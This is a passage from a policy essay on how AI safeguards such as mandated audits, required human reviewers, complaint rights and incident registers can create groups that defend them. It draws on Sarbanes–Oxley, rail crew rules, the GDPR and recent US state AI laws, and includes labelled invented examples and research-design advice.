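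Advocacy groups fill some of the gap. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist who studied 181 AI bills that US states considered between 2018 and 2022, thinks consumer groups led the push for laws protecting the public, while large technology companies led the push for laws promoting investment. He offered this as an impression in an interview with Grossmann (2025), *Making AI policy*, and his data did not measure it. Advocacy groups depend on donations, as do the committees that fund candidates who favour regulation, and donors can withdraw their support.

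A safeguard depends less on goodwill if it also gives a smaller group something to lose. For instance, portability rules in government contracts appeal to rival suppliers who want the agency's business. The table lists four things a safeguard can give such a group.

| What the safeguard gives | Who may defend it | Older case | Similar AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Auditors | Company audits under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
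| Jobs | People whom the rule requires to take part | Two-person train crews | California's SB 947 |
| Legal standing | Complaint groups and lawyers | Privacy complaints under the EU's GDPR | Complaints under the EU's AI Act |
| Information | Watchdogs, journalists and residents | The US register of toxic releases | Incident reports and algorithm registers |

### Paying the auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to check them. The accountants' main professional body had lobbied against the Senate bill behind the act, which moved supervision of auditors from the profession to a new board.

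Section 404 then brought accountants a lot of work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had expected companies to spend an average of $91,000 on their own part of the work, not counting auditors. An association of finance chiefs surveyed 217 mostly large companies and found that they spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year, including about $1.3 million on auditors. In 2007 the profession set up a policy organisation in Washington, the Center for Audit Quality. When members of the House tried to exempt small companies from the outside check in 2009, the Center and investor groups opposed them.

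The auditors lost that fight. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares from the check. Two years later it gave most newly listed companies up to five years' relief, and the SEC widened the exemption again in 2020. Large companies, which pay the highest fees, still need the check. Investors also wanted to keep it, so the auditors' lobbying explains only part of its survival. But the profession had gone from fighting the law to defending it, and the main thing that had changed was that auditors now earned fees from it.

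AI auditing was not yet an established profession. *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy* (Miller, 2025) reported that only a handful of companies offered independent audits to makers of automated decision tools in August 2025. Business groups used this as an argument against requiring audits. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, called the field immature when it opposed a California bill on AI auditors. The state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations described the field as "virtually non-existent". Opposing a requirement for this reason can prolong the shortage, because few firms will train AI auditors until someone has to hire them.

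The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes four bills from 2025 that included independent audit provisions from the start or added them later, then lost them. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement as part of the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

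Illinois kept its audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law covers companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the work, and must report serious departures from the law, weaknesses in the company's internal controls and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The developer then publishes a summary. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

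OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The opponents were mostly trade associations, including NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress. TechNet, another association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements without national standards. The delay until 2028 partly answers that objection by giving auditors and developers about 18 months to prepare.

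On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply to become "independent verification organizations", a higher, voluntary grade. Companies still have some reason to buy an audit, because a court may take it into account if someone sues over harm from the system, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. The next day Newsom signed SB 1119, which does require audits, but only of how companion chatbots protect children.

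Some of SB 813's supporters stood to gain work from it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill, and Eticas, which audits algorithms, registered in favour. The July draft planned a state commission on AI standards, and the legislators behind it agreed to reserve one seat for someone who "represents the accounting and auditing profession". Under AB 1405, licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of the rules on independence and reporting. The first organised defenders of AI audits may therefore come from accounting, an old profession with long experience of lobbying. This is not yet policy feedback, because these groups were hoping for a market that did not exist.

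TechNet opposed SB 813 for adding to a patchwork of state rules. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough about every use of AI. OpenAI's support came late. On the day of the signing, Lehane (2026) endorsed both laws and two others on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that OpenAI had declined to back some of the four before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in its models' capabilities. Since June, Anthropic had been calling for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models.

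### What an audit rule is worth to each side

In a hypothetical example, 20 developers each pay $2 million a year for audits, and ten audit firms split the $40 million, earning $4 million each. A developer with $500 million in revenue pays 0.4 percent of it, and one with $50 billion pays 0.004 percent.

Developers may have a stronger motive to fight over repeal than audit firms do. Each firm receives twice what a developer pays, but most of its fees go on wages and other costs. If it keeps 15 percent as profit, repeal would cost its owners $0.6 million a year, while each developer would save the full $2 million. Suppose either side can spend $1 million on a campaign that shifts the chance of repeal by 10 percentage points in its favour.

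| Invented example | One developer | One audit firm |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repeal on yearly profit | Gains $2 million | Loses $0.6 million |
| Effect over ten years | Gains $20 million | Loses $6 million |
| Expected value of the campaign | $2 million | $0.6 million |
| Would it pay for the campaign alone? | Yes | No |

A single developer would gain from paying for the whole campaign. A single audit firm would not, but two firms together would expect to save $1.2 million, and if all ten contributed through an association, each would pay $100,000 to protect $600,000. Their employees have even more at stake than the owners. Each firm's remaining $3.4 million would pay for 17 people at $200,000 each, or 170 across the industry, and many of them would have to find other work.

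So the audit rule gives its defenders less money than its opponents have, but it also gives them a reason to take part in the policy debate, which the public lacks. Developers may also fight less hard than the table implies. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, $2 million a year is hardly worth a public argument over safety, and the same fixed cost is a hundred times larger relative to revenue for a rival with $500 million. That may be one reason the largest developers accept audits, though OpenAI also told Illinois senators that matching laws in several states could set a national direction.

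### Required human jobs

A rule can require people in a process that might run without them. By the 1990s most American freight trains had a crew of two, an engineer and a conductor, down from about five in the 1960s. When railroads began considering one-person crews, the unions asked legislators to stop them, and several states passed laws requiring two.

The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a national two-person crew rule in 2016, three years after an unattended oil train with a one-man crew ran away and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 and declared that states could not make such rules. The two main train-crew unions and several states sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal. The agency adopted a two-person crew rule in 2024, after receiving more than 13,000 comments, nearly all in favour.

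Rail unions are far older than any of these laws, so crew rules cannot have created them. But each rule kept union members employed, and their dues helped pay for the next lawsuit. Germany has a better example of a group that formed after a safeguard became law. A federal law of 1977 made many companies appoint a data protection officer, who checks that the firm handles personal data lawfully, and the officers founded a national professional association in 1989. In 2019 the German parliament raised the threshold for appointing an officer from ten people regularly processing data to 20. The association campaigned against the change and lost. Officers in the smallest firms were easy to give up, as small companies had been for the auditors.

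AI rules of this kind can attract unions from the start. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss someone. The state's federation of unions sponsored it and the Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on September 30. The law protects the workers subject to these decisions more than the managers who make them, so unions have an interest both in having a person decide and in being able to argue with that person. Staffing minimums in public-sector union agreements would give caseworkers a similar stake.

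### A right to complain

Legal rights are more useful to people who can share the work of using them. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and applied it from May 25, 2018. It lets people who think an organisation has misused their data complain to a regulator or ask a nonprofit to complain for them. Max Schrems, an Austrian who had been pursuing Facebook over privacy since he was a law student, founded such a nonprofit, noyb (short for "none of your business"), in 2017. On the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

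Two of those complaints led to fines of €390 million against Meta in 2023. When the European Commission proposed narrowing parts of the GDPR in November 2025, noyb was among the first to publish detailed objections. Schrems would probably have kept suing technology companies without the GDPR, but the law gave his supporters a cheaper route than a court and a reason to fund an organisation that could use it. Because noyb is funded by its members and receives no money under the GDPR, its defence of the law depends on enough people continuing to care rather than on fees.

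The American laws on advanced AI create no such group. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) points out that in California, New York and Illinois only the state attorney general can enforce them. If an attorney general ignores a missing audit, nobody else can sue the developer under that state's law.

Legislators have some reason to be wary of private lawsuits. An old California privacy law let people sue over tracking technology for $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, and lawyers began to apply it to ordinary websites. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than 4,700 digital wiretapping suits since 2022, about two-thirds of which included this claim. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 690, which lets only the attorney general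 bring the claim when it concerns a website or app. He complained that lawyers were extracting settlements from small businesses.

The right to sue had given those lawyers a strong reason to defend the law, but their success turned the legislature against them. The amount of money probably mattered a great deal. People who complain to a European regulator receive no automatic payment, so there is little profit in filing thousands of complaints over trivial breaches. An AI law could likewise let people and nonprofits demand that a developer or agency carry out its duties, but award damages only to those who can prove harm.

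### Registers and incident reports

Watchdog groups need facts, which are expensive to collect when companies don't have to share them. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year, and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the figures in a database, the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1989 two nonprofits started the Right-to-Know Network, which let anyone with a computer and a modem look up a local factory.

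When the EPA proposed in 2005 to let more factories file a shorter, less detailed form, groups that used the data organised against it. The agency received more than 100,000 comments, most of them hostile. It adopted a milder version the next year anyway, several states sued, and Congress restored the old rules in 2009. This is unusually direct evidence of a safeguard creating its own defenders, because the network of groups did not exist before the data did. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade, although some factories had only changed how they estimated them.

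SB 315 could supply similar material. Developers must report dangerous incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also publish their safety frameworks and audit summaries. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and monthly updates on those concerns. But journalists can't use an incident report that stays in a government office, and a summary written by the developer may leave out what a critic would look for. The toxic register worked because people could look up the factory near their home. The Dutch register of government algorithms comes closer to this, since a claimant can look up a system used by a particular office.

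Some evidence suggests that public-interest groups use the facts they have. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI policy, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Allowing for the length of the comments, civil society groups, universities and government bodies cited significantly more research and law than businesses did, and businesses supplied less evidence overall. The study left out comments under two pages and attachments such as reports, and it did not test whether anyone's evidence changed a decision. Earlier research cited in the paper found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters, so information may help watchdogs make a better case without helping them win.

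### The European delay

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Developers must test and document these systems and register many of them in a public database. A person must be able to oversee them. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to a regulator. On paper, the act would give something to all four kinds of defender.

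Most of these duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had come into force on the 27th. The law postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. The European Commission argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Over 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of changes to digital law that contained the delay, saying it would weaken existing protections.

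Companies could already calculate their compliance costs, but hardly anyone yet had a job, fee, complaint or useful database entry that depended on the high-risk rules. Clean energy credits in the United States faced the same problem in 2025, when some of the factories that might have built support for them had not yet opened. The late standards made a delay likely anyway, so the European vote is only weak evidence that a lack of defenders decided the outcome.

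The Commission's package had also proposed dropping the duty to register systems that developers themselves judge to be exempt from the high-risk rules. But data protection authorities, which the GDPR had made larger and more powerful, objected, and the member states' governments restored the duty in their version. The delay, meanwhile, gives companies 16 more months to oppose the main duties, and firms that had begun hiring compliance staff for 2026 have less reason to keep them.

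### Defenders of the form

A group that earns its income from a safeguard wants it to continue, but does not necessarily want it to work. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Andersen risked losing all of that if it refused to sign the accounts. In the invented example, auditors would depend on each client even more than in ordinary accounting, because ten audit firms share 20 developers, an average of two clients each. A firm that lost one of its two clients after reporting a serious failure would lose half its income from AI.

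To limit conflicts of interest, AB 1405 bars auditors from taking a job in which a financial or personal interest would be likely to affect their judgement, and from reviewing their own earlier work. Nobody may audit an activity they were responsible for at the company within the past 12 months. Sarbanes–Oxley has similar provisions, and also bans many kinds of consulting for audit clients and has a public board inspect the auditors. But clients still pay their auditors. Germany also has rules on auditor independence, yet the payments company Wirecard got clean audits for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing.

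Changing who pays auditors may do more. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Plants usually chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers picked the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

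An AI audit law could copy this by having each of the 20 developers pay its $2 million into a fund, which the state would use to pay auditors it assigned. The audit firms would still earn $4 million each and still have a reason to defend the law, but they could find fault with a developer without losing its business. Anthropic's proposals include pooled funding of this kind. This would make auditors dependent on the state instead, and a government that wants good news about its AI industry could choose lenient auditors. Assigning them at random would make that harder.

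Another problem with SB 315, besides money, is that auditors check whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. An auditor can find that a company kept its promises even though it released a dangerous model, as Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, told Dougherty. Some frameworks are so vague that there is little to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one that says the company "may" seek outside advice. Developers have good reason to write promises they cannot break, and an audit firm earns the same fee for checking them. The center still defends this modest start because experts do not yet agree on how to measure a model's safety.

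Newsom seems to want more than that. On September 18 he ordered officials and outside experts to report by November 16 on whether verification organisations could work on site at the leading AI companies and check their risk assessments as well as their paperwork. If California required this, the accountants would probably be less suited to the work than specialists in AI testing, and might resist a better safeguard to protect the one they know how to sell.

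### Reviewers who only sign

Human review can become a formality even when everyone means well. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look legitimate.

Lack of time is one reason reviewers come to agree with a system. In a hypothetical agency, 50 reviewers must approve 10,000 of a system's refusals every day. Each reviewer has 200 cases, or 2.4 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. Almost all the reviewers will learn to agree with the system. If the law required the agency to allow 15 minutes per case, each reviewer could handle 32 a day and the agency would need 313 reviewers.

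A union has reason to ask for the 15 minutes, since that would bring in 263 more members. Staff and claimants want the same thing here. If the system becomes reliable enough that claimants would be better off with a quick answer and a good appeal, their interests would diverge, because the union would still want the 313 posts.

American railroads had a long dispute of this kind over firemen, who tended the fire on steam engines. Diesel engines had no fire, but in 1937 the railroads agreed to carry firemen on most of them. The firemen's union argued that a second pair of eyes made trains safer, and it fought for the jobs for decades. In 1962 a presidential commission recommended ending most of them, and in 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike. The union did not settle until 1972. The safety benefit of the modern crew rule is also uncertain. When the Federal Railroad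 Administration first proposed the rule, it conceded that it had no conclusive data on whether one-person crews were less safe.

Groups with different interests can partly correct one another. A German woman who had been refused a loan complained to a data protection authority about the credit-scoring company Schufa, and her case reached the EU's highest court. In 2023 the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so adding a bank employee's signature does not necessarily avoid the GDPR's limits. Reviewers and unions would probably not have brought that case, because it showed how little the human step mattered. SB 947 may need the same kind of test, since an employer could have a manager approve every dismissal the software recommends and claim not to have relied on the software alone.

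Agencies can also check the reviewers without waiting for a lawsuit, by slipping cases with known errors into their work and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch few, the agency has to give them more time or admit that the safeguard is not working. Staff may dislike these tests, but they can use the results to argue for smaller caseloads. The threat of dismissal is another pressure, and the GDPR reduces it for data protection officers by forbidding employers to dismiss them for doing their job.

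An expiry date would force defenders of an audit or staffing rule to show every few years that it still served its purpose, but the rule might never gain defenders. An audit firm that spends two years training specialists will want to know that developers must still hire them in the third year, and an early expiry date would leave the rule as exposed as Europe's high-risk duties were in the summer of 2026. A review after five or six years, with the rule continuing unless legislators vote to change it, would give firms time to recover their training costs and would also leave them in a strong position when the review came.

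## Whether these effects can be planned and measured

Legislators choosing between an expiry date and a scheduled review need to guess how a law will change the politics around it, but they rarely try. In 2019 Pierson and the political scientist Jacob Hacker edited a collection of papers on designing policies with their later political effects in mind. Its publisher, the American Academy of Political and Social Science (AAPSS, 2019), noted that research on policy feedback seldom leads to practical advice.

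Hacker and Pierson want anyone drafting a policy to ask whether it will create "positive political effects", meaning continued and ideally growing efforts to solve the problem. Hacker made the same case in the online publication EconoFact. What counts as positive depends on the drafter's aims. A minister who wants benefits offices to automate faster and a lawyer who wants a person to hear every appeal could both ask this question and would design different policies.

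Patashnik and Weaver make a similar complaint in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020) about policy analysts, who usually compare options by cost-effectiveness and fairness and consider politics only to judge whether an option can pass. According to the Watson Institute (2020) at Brown University, the paper offers a checklist of risk factors and warning signs that a policy may not last. An analyst who took this approach to an AI purchase would also ask who gains in the first year, who loses later, and whether anyone will still know how to do the work by hand.

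### Tools for shaping later politics

Either side of an argument over AI could use each of the main design tools.

| Tool | Used for more delegation | Used for more control |
|---|---|---|
| Early, visible benefits | Claimants get faster payments before anyone has met the system's errors | Claimants get a named caseworker and a free appeal from the first day |
| Delayed costs | Staff cuts begin after the next election | Developers pay for audits only from the third year |
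| Sunset date | A rule requiring human review lapses unless legislators renew it | The system's authority to refuse claims lapses unless legislators renew it |
| Scheduled review | The system's own managers report on its savings | An outside body reports on errors and appeals |
| Pilot | The system gets easy cases, which produce good figures for expansion | The agency must show that it can return to human decisions before it expands |

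When governments raise the pension age, they often legislate years ahead, so people close to retirement lose nothing and younger workers have time to adjust. Delaying costs in this way works less well for an AI safeguard, because the payments may be another group's income. If developers pay for audits only from the third year, auditors earn nothing from them until then and have little reason to defend the requirement. A government could avoid this by paying for the first audits itself and charging developers later.

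A sunset date, an expiry date written into a law, leaves the decision to whoever holds power when it arrives. Congress set most of its 2017 personal income tax cuts to expire in December 2025. Letting them lapse would have raised taxes for most households, and in July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. That autumn, a temporary increase in health insurance subsidies was also due to expire. More than 20 million people received these subsidies, and Senate Democrats blocked government funding for 43 days to try to save the increase. The Republican majority needed 60 Senate votes to pass a funding law, but it could end the increase without passing anything, and it let the increase lapse.

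A scheduled review also depends on who runs it. An agency that supplies all the evidence for a review of its own AI system could steer the result, as Social Security's officials did with their advisory councils.

A pilot protects people's control only if they can still reverse it in practice. In the earlier hypothetical example, an office cut its caseworkers from 1,000 to 300 and needed almost five years to rebuild. Suppose it had instead sent a random tenth of its 500,000 yearly applications to caseworkers. Those 50,000 cases would require another 100 caseworkers, bringing the staff to 400, enough to train 200 recruits a year. The office could then return to 1,000 in three years if nobody left. Because the cases were chosen at random, it could also compare the system's decisions with human ones. Budget officials would probably want to cut the 100 extra salaries once the system seemed reliable.

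Some design advice relies on people not noticing what a policy does. *Limiting Policy Backlash* suggests that reformers make more use of low-visibility taxes and make programmes more redistributive only after they are well established. An agency could similarly introduce AI where claimants would not see it and expand its role later. This might reduce opposition, but it would also deprive claimants of the chance to object while objecting was still easy. Hiding benefits also has a practical drawback, since Mettler's research suggests that people do not defend a programme they don't know they use.

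### Planning in the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 is a useful test of planning because researchers could watch its politics develop from the start. Congress passed it without any Republican votes. It opened Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to more adults and created marketplaces where people without employer insurance could buy private plans, often with a subsidy.

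Some of the timing favoured the law. Within six months of its passage, insurers had to let young adults stay on their parents' plans until 26 and stop refusing children with existing illnesses, while the unpopular charge for going without insurance did not begin until 2014. But the marketplaces and the Medicaid expansion also began in 2014, partly because a late start reduced the cost over the ten years covered by Congress's estimates. Democrats lost the House in November 2010, more than three years before most of the benefits arrived.

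Eileen Burgin studied how Congress wrote the law and found that its drafters gave little careful thought to how their choices would affect its future, and failed to anticipate the problems of carrying it out and sustaining it. She attributed this to pressure to pass something, overwork, and limited room for changes in the final stages. Legislators may well know that a law's design affects later politics and still accept whatever design can pass.

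Several delayed provisions never took effect. The legal scholar Scheffler (2024) calls the lost parts of the law its "ghosts" and argues that the remaining law is far more modest in several respects than the one Congress passed. One of the delayed provisions was a tax on expensive employer health plans, due to start in 2018. Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019. The delay gave employers and unions years to campaign against the tax before it could raise any money.

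Early benefits did not reliably create supporters either. The rule for young adults was popular and widely used, but Jacqueline Chattopadhyay compared people just below and just above the age limit and found little effect on political participation. Those covered by the rule got their insurance from a private company through a parent, which made the government's role easy to miss.

Oberlander and Weaver (2015), in *Unraveling from Within?*, judged that the Affordable Care Act's political foundations were still weak after five years, partly because of the law's own effects. It had cost some employers and taxpayers money, opponents could keep challenging it in court, and politicians had reasons to keep criticising it.

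William Hobbs and Daniel Hopkins found that different parts of the Affordable Care Act moved opinion in opposite directions. People who bought insurance in the marketplaces became more favourable to the law than those who stayed uninsured. People in their early sixties whose premiums the law had capped also became more favourable, while marketplace customers whose local premiums rose sharply became less so. These effects roughly cancelled out, so a survey that reported only average opinion would have missed the supporters and opponents the law had created.

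Campbell (2020), in *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks*, adds that the law's beneficiaries could not recognise one another as easily as pensioners can. They gained insurance from different sources and for different reasons, and few organisations brought them together. She also thinks the benefits were often too small or indirect to affect politics much, because many people still had high medical bills and insurance improves a household's finances only when someone needs care.

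Party loyalty was another obstacle. Democrats' and Republicans' support for the law differed by 60 to 70 percentage points. In one field experiment, Republicans looking for insurance were more likely to sign up when researchers sent them to a private website instead of the government's. Galvin and Thurston doubt that parties can build lasting majorities through policy, because many policies create little support and few change people's party loyalties.

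Even so, the ACA survived in 2017, when Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency but could not agree on a replacement that would avoid taking insurance from 20 million or more people. Approval of the law was also higher in states that had expanded Medicaid, but only after the 2016 election made repeal a serious threat. An AI safeguard might likewise have few visible defenders until someone tries to remove it.

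### Feedback or an outside cause?

If a state subsidises AI and later loosens its limits on delegation, the looser limits could be feedback from the subsidy, or the industry could already have been strong enough to win both policies. The subsidy could also be only part of the cause, if it strengthens a group that wins only because a friendly party has come to power.

A researcher could easily mistake an outside cause for feedback. In an invented example, 20 of 40 states have a strong AI industry and 20 have a weak one.

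| Invented example: states that later loosened their limits | Subsidised AI early | Did not subsidise AI early |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI industry | 9 of 15 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Weak AI industry | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| All states | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Across all the states, those that subsidised AI were 20 percentage points more likely to loosen their limits. But among states with equally strong industries, the subsidy made no difference. The overall gap arose because states with strong industries were more likely both to subsidise AI and to loosen their limits. If 12 of the 15 subsidised states with strong industries had loosened their limits, their rate would have been 80 percent, against 60 percent for unsubsidised states with strong industries. That would suggest that the subsidy helped an industry that was already strong.

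Researchers have to measure each industry's strength before the subsidy begins. If they measure it later, in 2029, some industries may be strong because of the subsidy, and comparing only equally strong industries would then hide the feedback they want to find. They also cannot control for a cause they have not measured, such as a governor's enthusiasm for technology.

### Comparing places that automate at different times

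A staggered rollout, in which a policy reaches different places at different times, gives researchers a better comparison. For example, an agency might automate its service in the north of a country in 2027 and in the south in 2030. Researchers could survey people in both regions in 2026 and 2029 on whether they support automated decisions.

| Invented example | Support in 2026 | Support in 2029 | Change |
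|---|---|---|---|
| North, automated in 2027 | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| South, not yet automated | 41% | 45% | 4 points |

The method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the south from the change in the north:

(48 − 40) − (45 − 41) = 4 percentage points

Measuring only the change in the north would give an effect of 8 points, but support also rose in the south, where the service had not changed. Comparing the regions only in 2029 would give an effect of 3 points and leave out the south's small lead in 2026.

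The estimate is valid only if support in the north would also have risen by 4 points without automation. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether support changed by similar amounts in both regions in earlier years. Agencies often start where staff are keen and people are used to digital services, and support may already have been growing faster there. Choosing by lottery which regions automate first would help, ideally among many small regions, because two regions may differ by chance. If news of a scandal in the north also lowered support in the south, the estimate would miss part of the drop.

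The surveys must also be large enough. If each of the four surveys questioned 1,000 different people, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10. With 5,000 people in each survey, the margin would be just under 3 points, and the researchers could be fairly confident that support had risen.

Hopkins and Parish used this method on a real rollout in *The Medicaid Expansion and Attitudes Toward the Affordable Care Act*. In 2012 the Supreme Court made the Medicaid expansion optional for states, which weakened the law but let researchers compare states that expanded Medicaid with states that didn't. Hopkins and Parish found that the expansion made lower-income Americans more favourable to the ACA.

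Campbell supports such studies but thinks they can miss slow effects. Many of them assume that people acquire new interests almost as soon as they receive a benefit, whereas Social Security took decades to make older people so politically active. The comparison also ends in 2030, when the south automates and no unautomated region is left, although people may only then be starting to get used to the system.

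She also points out that most of these studies measure the "feed" but not the "back". A 4-point rise in support is policy feedback only if it affects a later decision. Richard Fording and Dana Patton followed the whole process for Medicaid. Republican governors who expanded the programme angered many of their own voters and responded by adding work requirements. Other states then copied those requirements, including some that had never expanded Medicaid. An equivalent AI study would have to follow an agency from its first system, through the reactions of staff and claimants, to its next decision on delegation.

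### How strong the existing evidence is

Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, numerically compared the results of 65 published studies. The effects varied widely, as did the policies and outcomes studied. Effects on political participation and engagement were larger than those on other outcomes. The reported average may be too high, because journals are often less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

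Some of the best evidence comes from cases where chance or timing gave researchers a fair comparison.

| Policy | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's health insurance lottery, 2008 | Winners and losers of the lottery | Winners voted more in that year's presidential election, but the effect soon faded |
| Medicaid expansion under the ACA | Neighbouring counties on either side of a state border | Registration and turnout rose among people with low incomes, but the effect on turnout faded |
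| China's rural pension | Places that received it in different years | Trust in local and central government rose |
| A cut to Danish student grants | People interviewed before and after the announcement | People interviewed afterwards were less satisfied with the government |
| Mexico's cash payments to poor families | Villages that joined earlier and later, by random choice | A first study found more support for the governing party, but a later one found no effect |

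The Mexican case shows that even a randomised study can mislead. In the original study, Ana De La O reported that the payments won votes for the governing party. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera later corrected errors in the data and found that the payments had not affected the party's support.

The Medicare drug benefit, which left older people's views on the role of government unchanged, is one of the clearest null results. Morgan and Campbell found that those who joined its private plans did not become more supportive of private accounts for Social Security or less committed to funding traditional Medicare, although supporters and critics had both expected the plans to make people more comfortable with private provision. Most people in the survey knew that Republicans had created the popular benefit, but this did not make them trust Republicans more on health policy. Traceability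 may therefore be necessary for a party to get credit without being enough on its own.

This benefit resembles many public AI systems in that the government pays and a private company supplies the service. If a new benefit worth hundreds of dollars a year did not change older people's views on private provision, a slightly faster decision from an AI system probably won't change claimants' views on automation. A wrongful debt might change those views, because it is a loss.

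Much of the evidence on interest groups comes from detailed histories of single policies, such as Civil War pensions and Social Security. These histories can show who lobbied whom and why, but researchers often chose a policy because it had lasted and then looked for the reason. They may have overlooked similar policies that created no lobby and disappeared. Studying failures too, as Stokes did with state energy laws, reduces this bias.

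In *The psychological underpinnings of policy feedback effects*, Larsen repeats Campbell's 2012 criticism that researchers pay too much attention to whether effects exist and too little to how they arise, and he thinks little has changed since. The mechanism matters for AI because nobody can safely apply a finding about pensions to software without knowing whether the effect came from money, from visibility or from how officials treated people.

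### How to test the theory on AI

Several AI rollouts already provide the differences in timing that such a study needs. US agencies have been ordering chatbots through OneGov since August 2025. USAspending.gov, the government's public database of contracts and grants, records what each agency pays each supplier, and agencies publish lists of their AI uses. Companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter, including the issues they lobbied on and the institutions they contacted. These reports do not divide spending by issue, so researchers would also have to read companies' comments on proposed rules to learn what the companies wanted.

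Staff opinion will be harder to trace. The government surveys its employees through the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, but it cancelled the survey for 2025, the year the $1 chatbots arrived. Agencies also chose when to order the chatbots, and the most enthusiastic probably ordered first.

South Korea's data vouchers might offer a fairer comparison, because in 2025 the program had about ten applicants for every place. If the ministry scored the applications and kept the scores, researchers could compare firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the voucher. Researchers could then check which firms joined a trade association or responded to government consultations on AI.

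American states adopted their sales tax exemptions for data centres in different years, and many publish lobbying registers and legislators' votes. But the industry had lobbied for the exemptions, so researchers would need lobbying records from before each one passed to judge its effect.

The theory also needs predictions that could fail. Otherwise, a researcher can fit it to either outcome by calling a rise in support for automation self-reinforcing feedback and a fall self-undermining feedback. For a fair test, researchers would state, before the results are in, which group's support they expect to change, in which direction and by when. The deadlines below are suggestions.

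| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Firms that win AI subsidies lobby more for AI adoption | After three years, they lobby no more than similar firms that narrowly missed out |
| Offices that automate early delegate more later | After five years, they are no more likely to delegate a further decision than similar offices that waited |
| Staff cuts weaken resistance to delegation | Unions and staff oppose the next proposal just as effectively in offices that made deep cuts |
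| Audit requirements create defenders | By 2032, auditors in Illinois have not organised or opposed attempts to weaken SB 315 |

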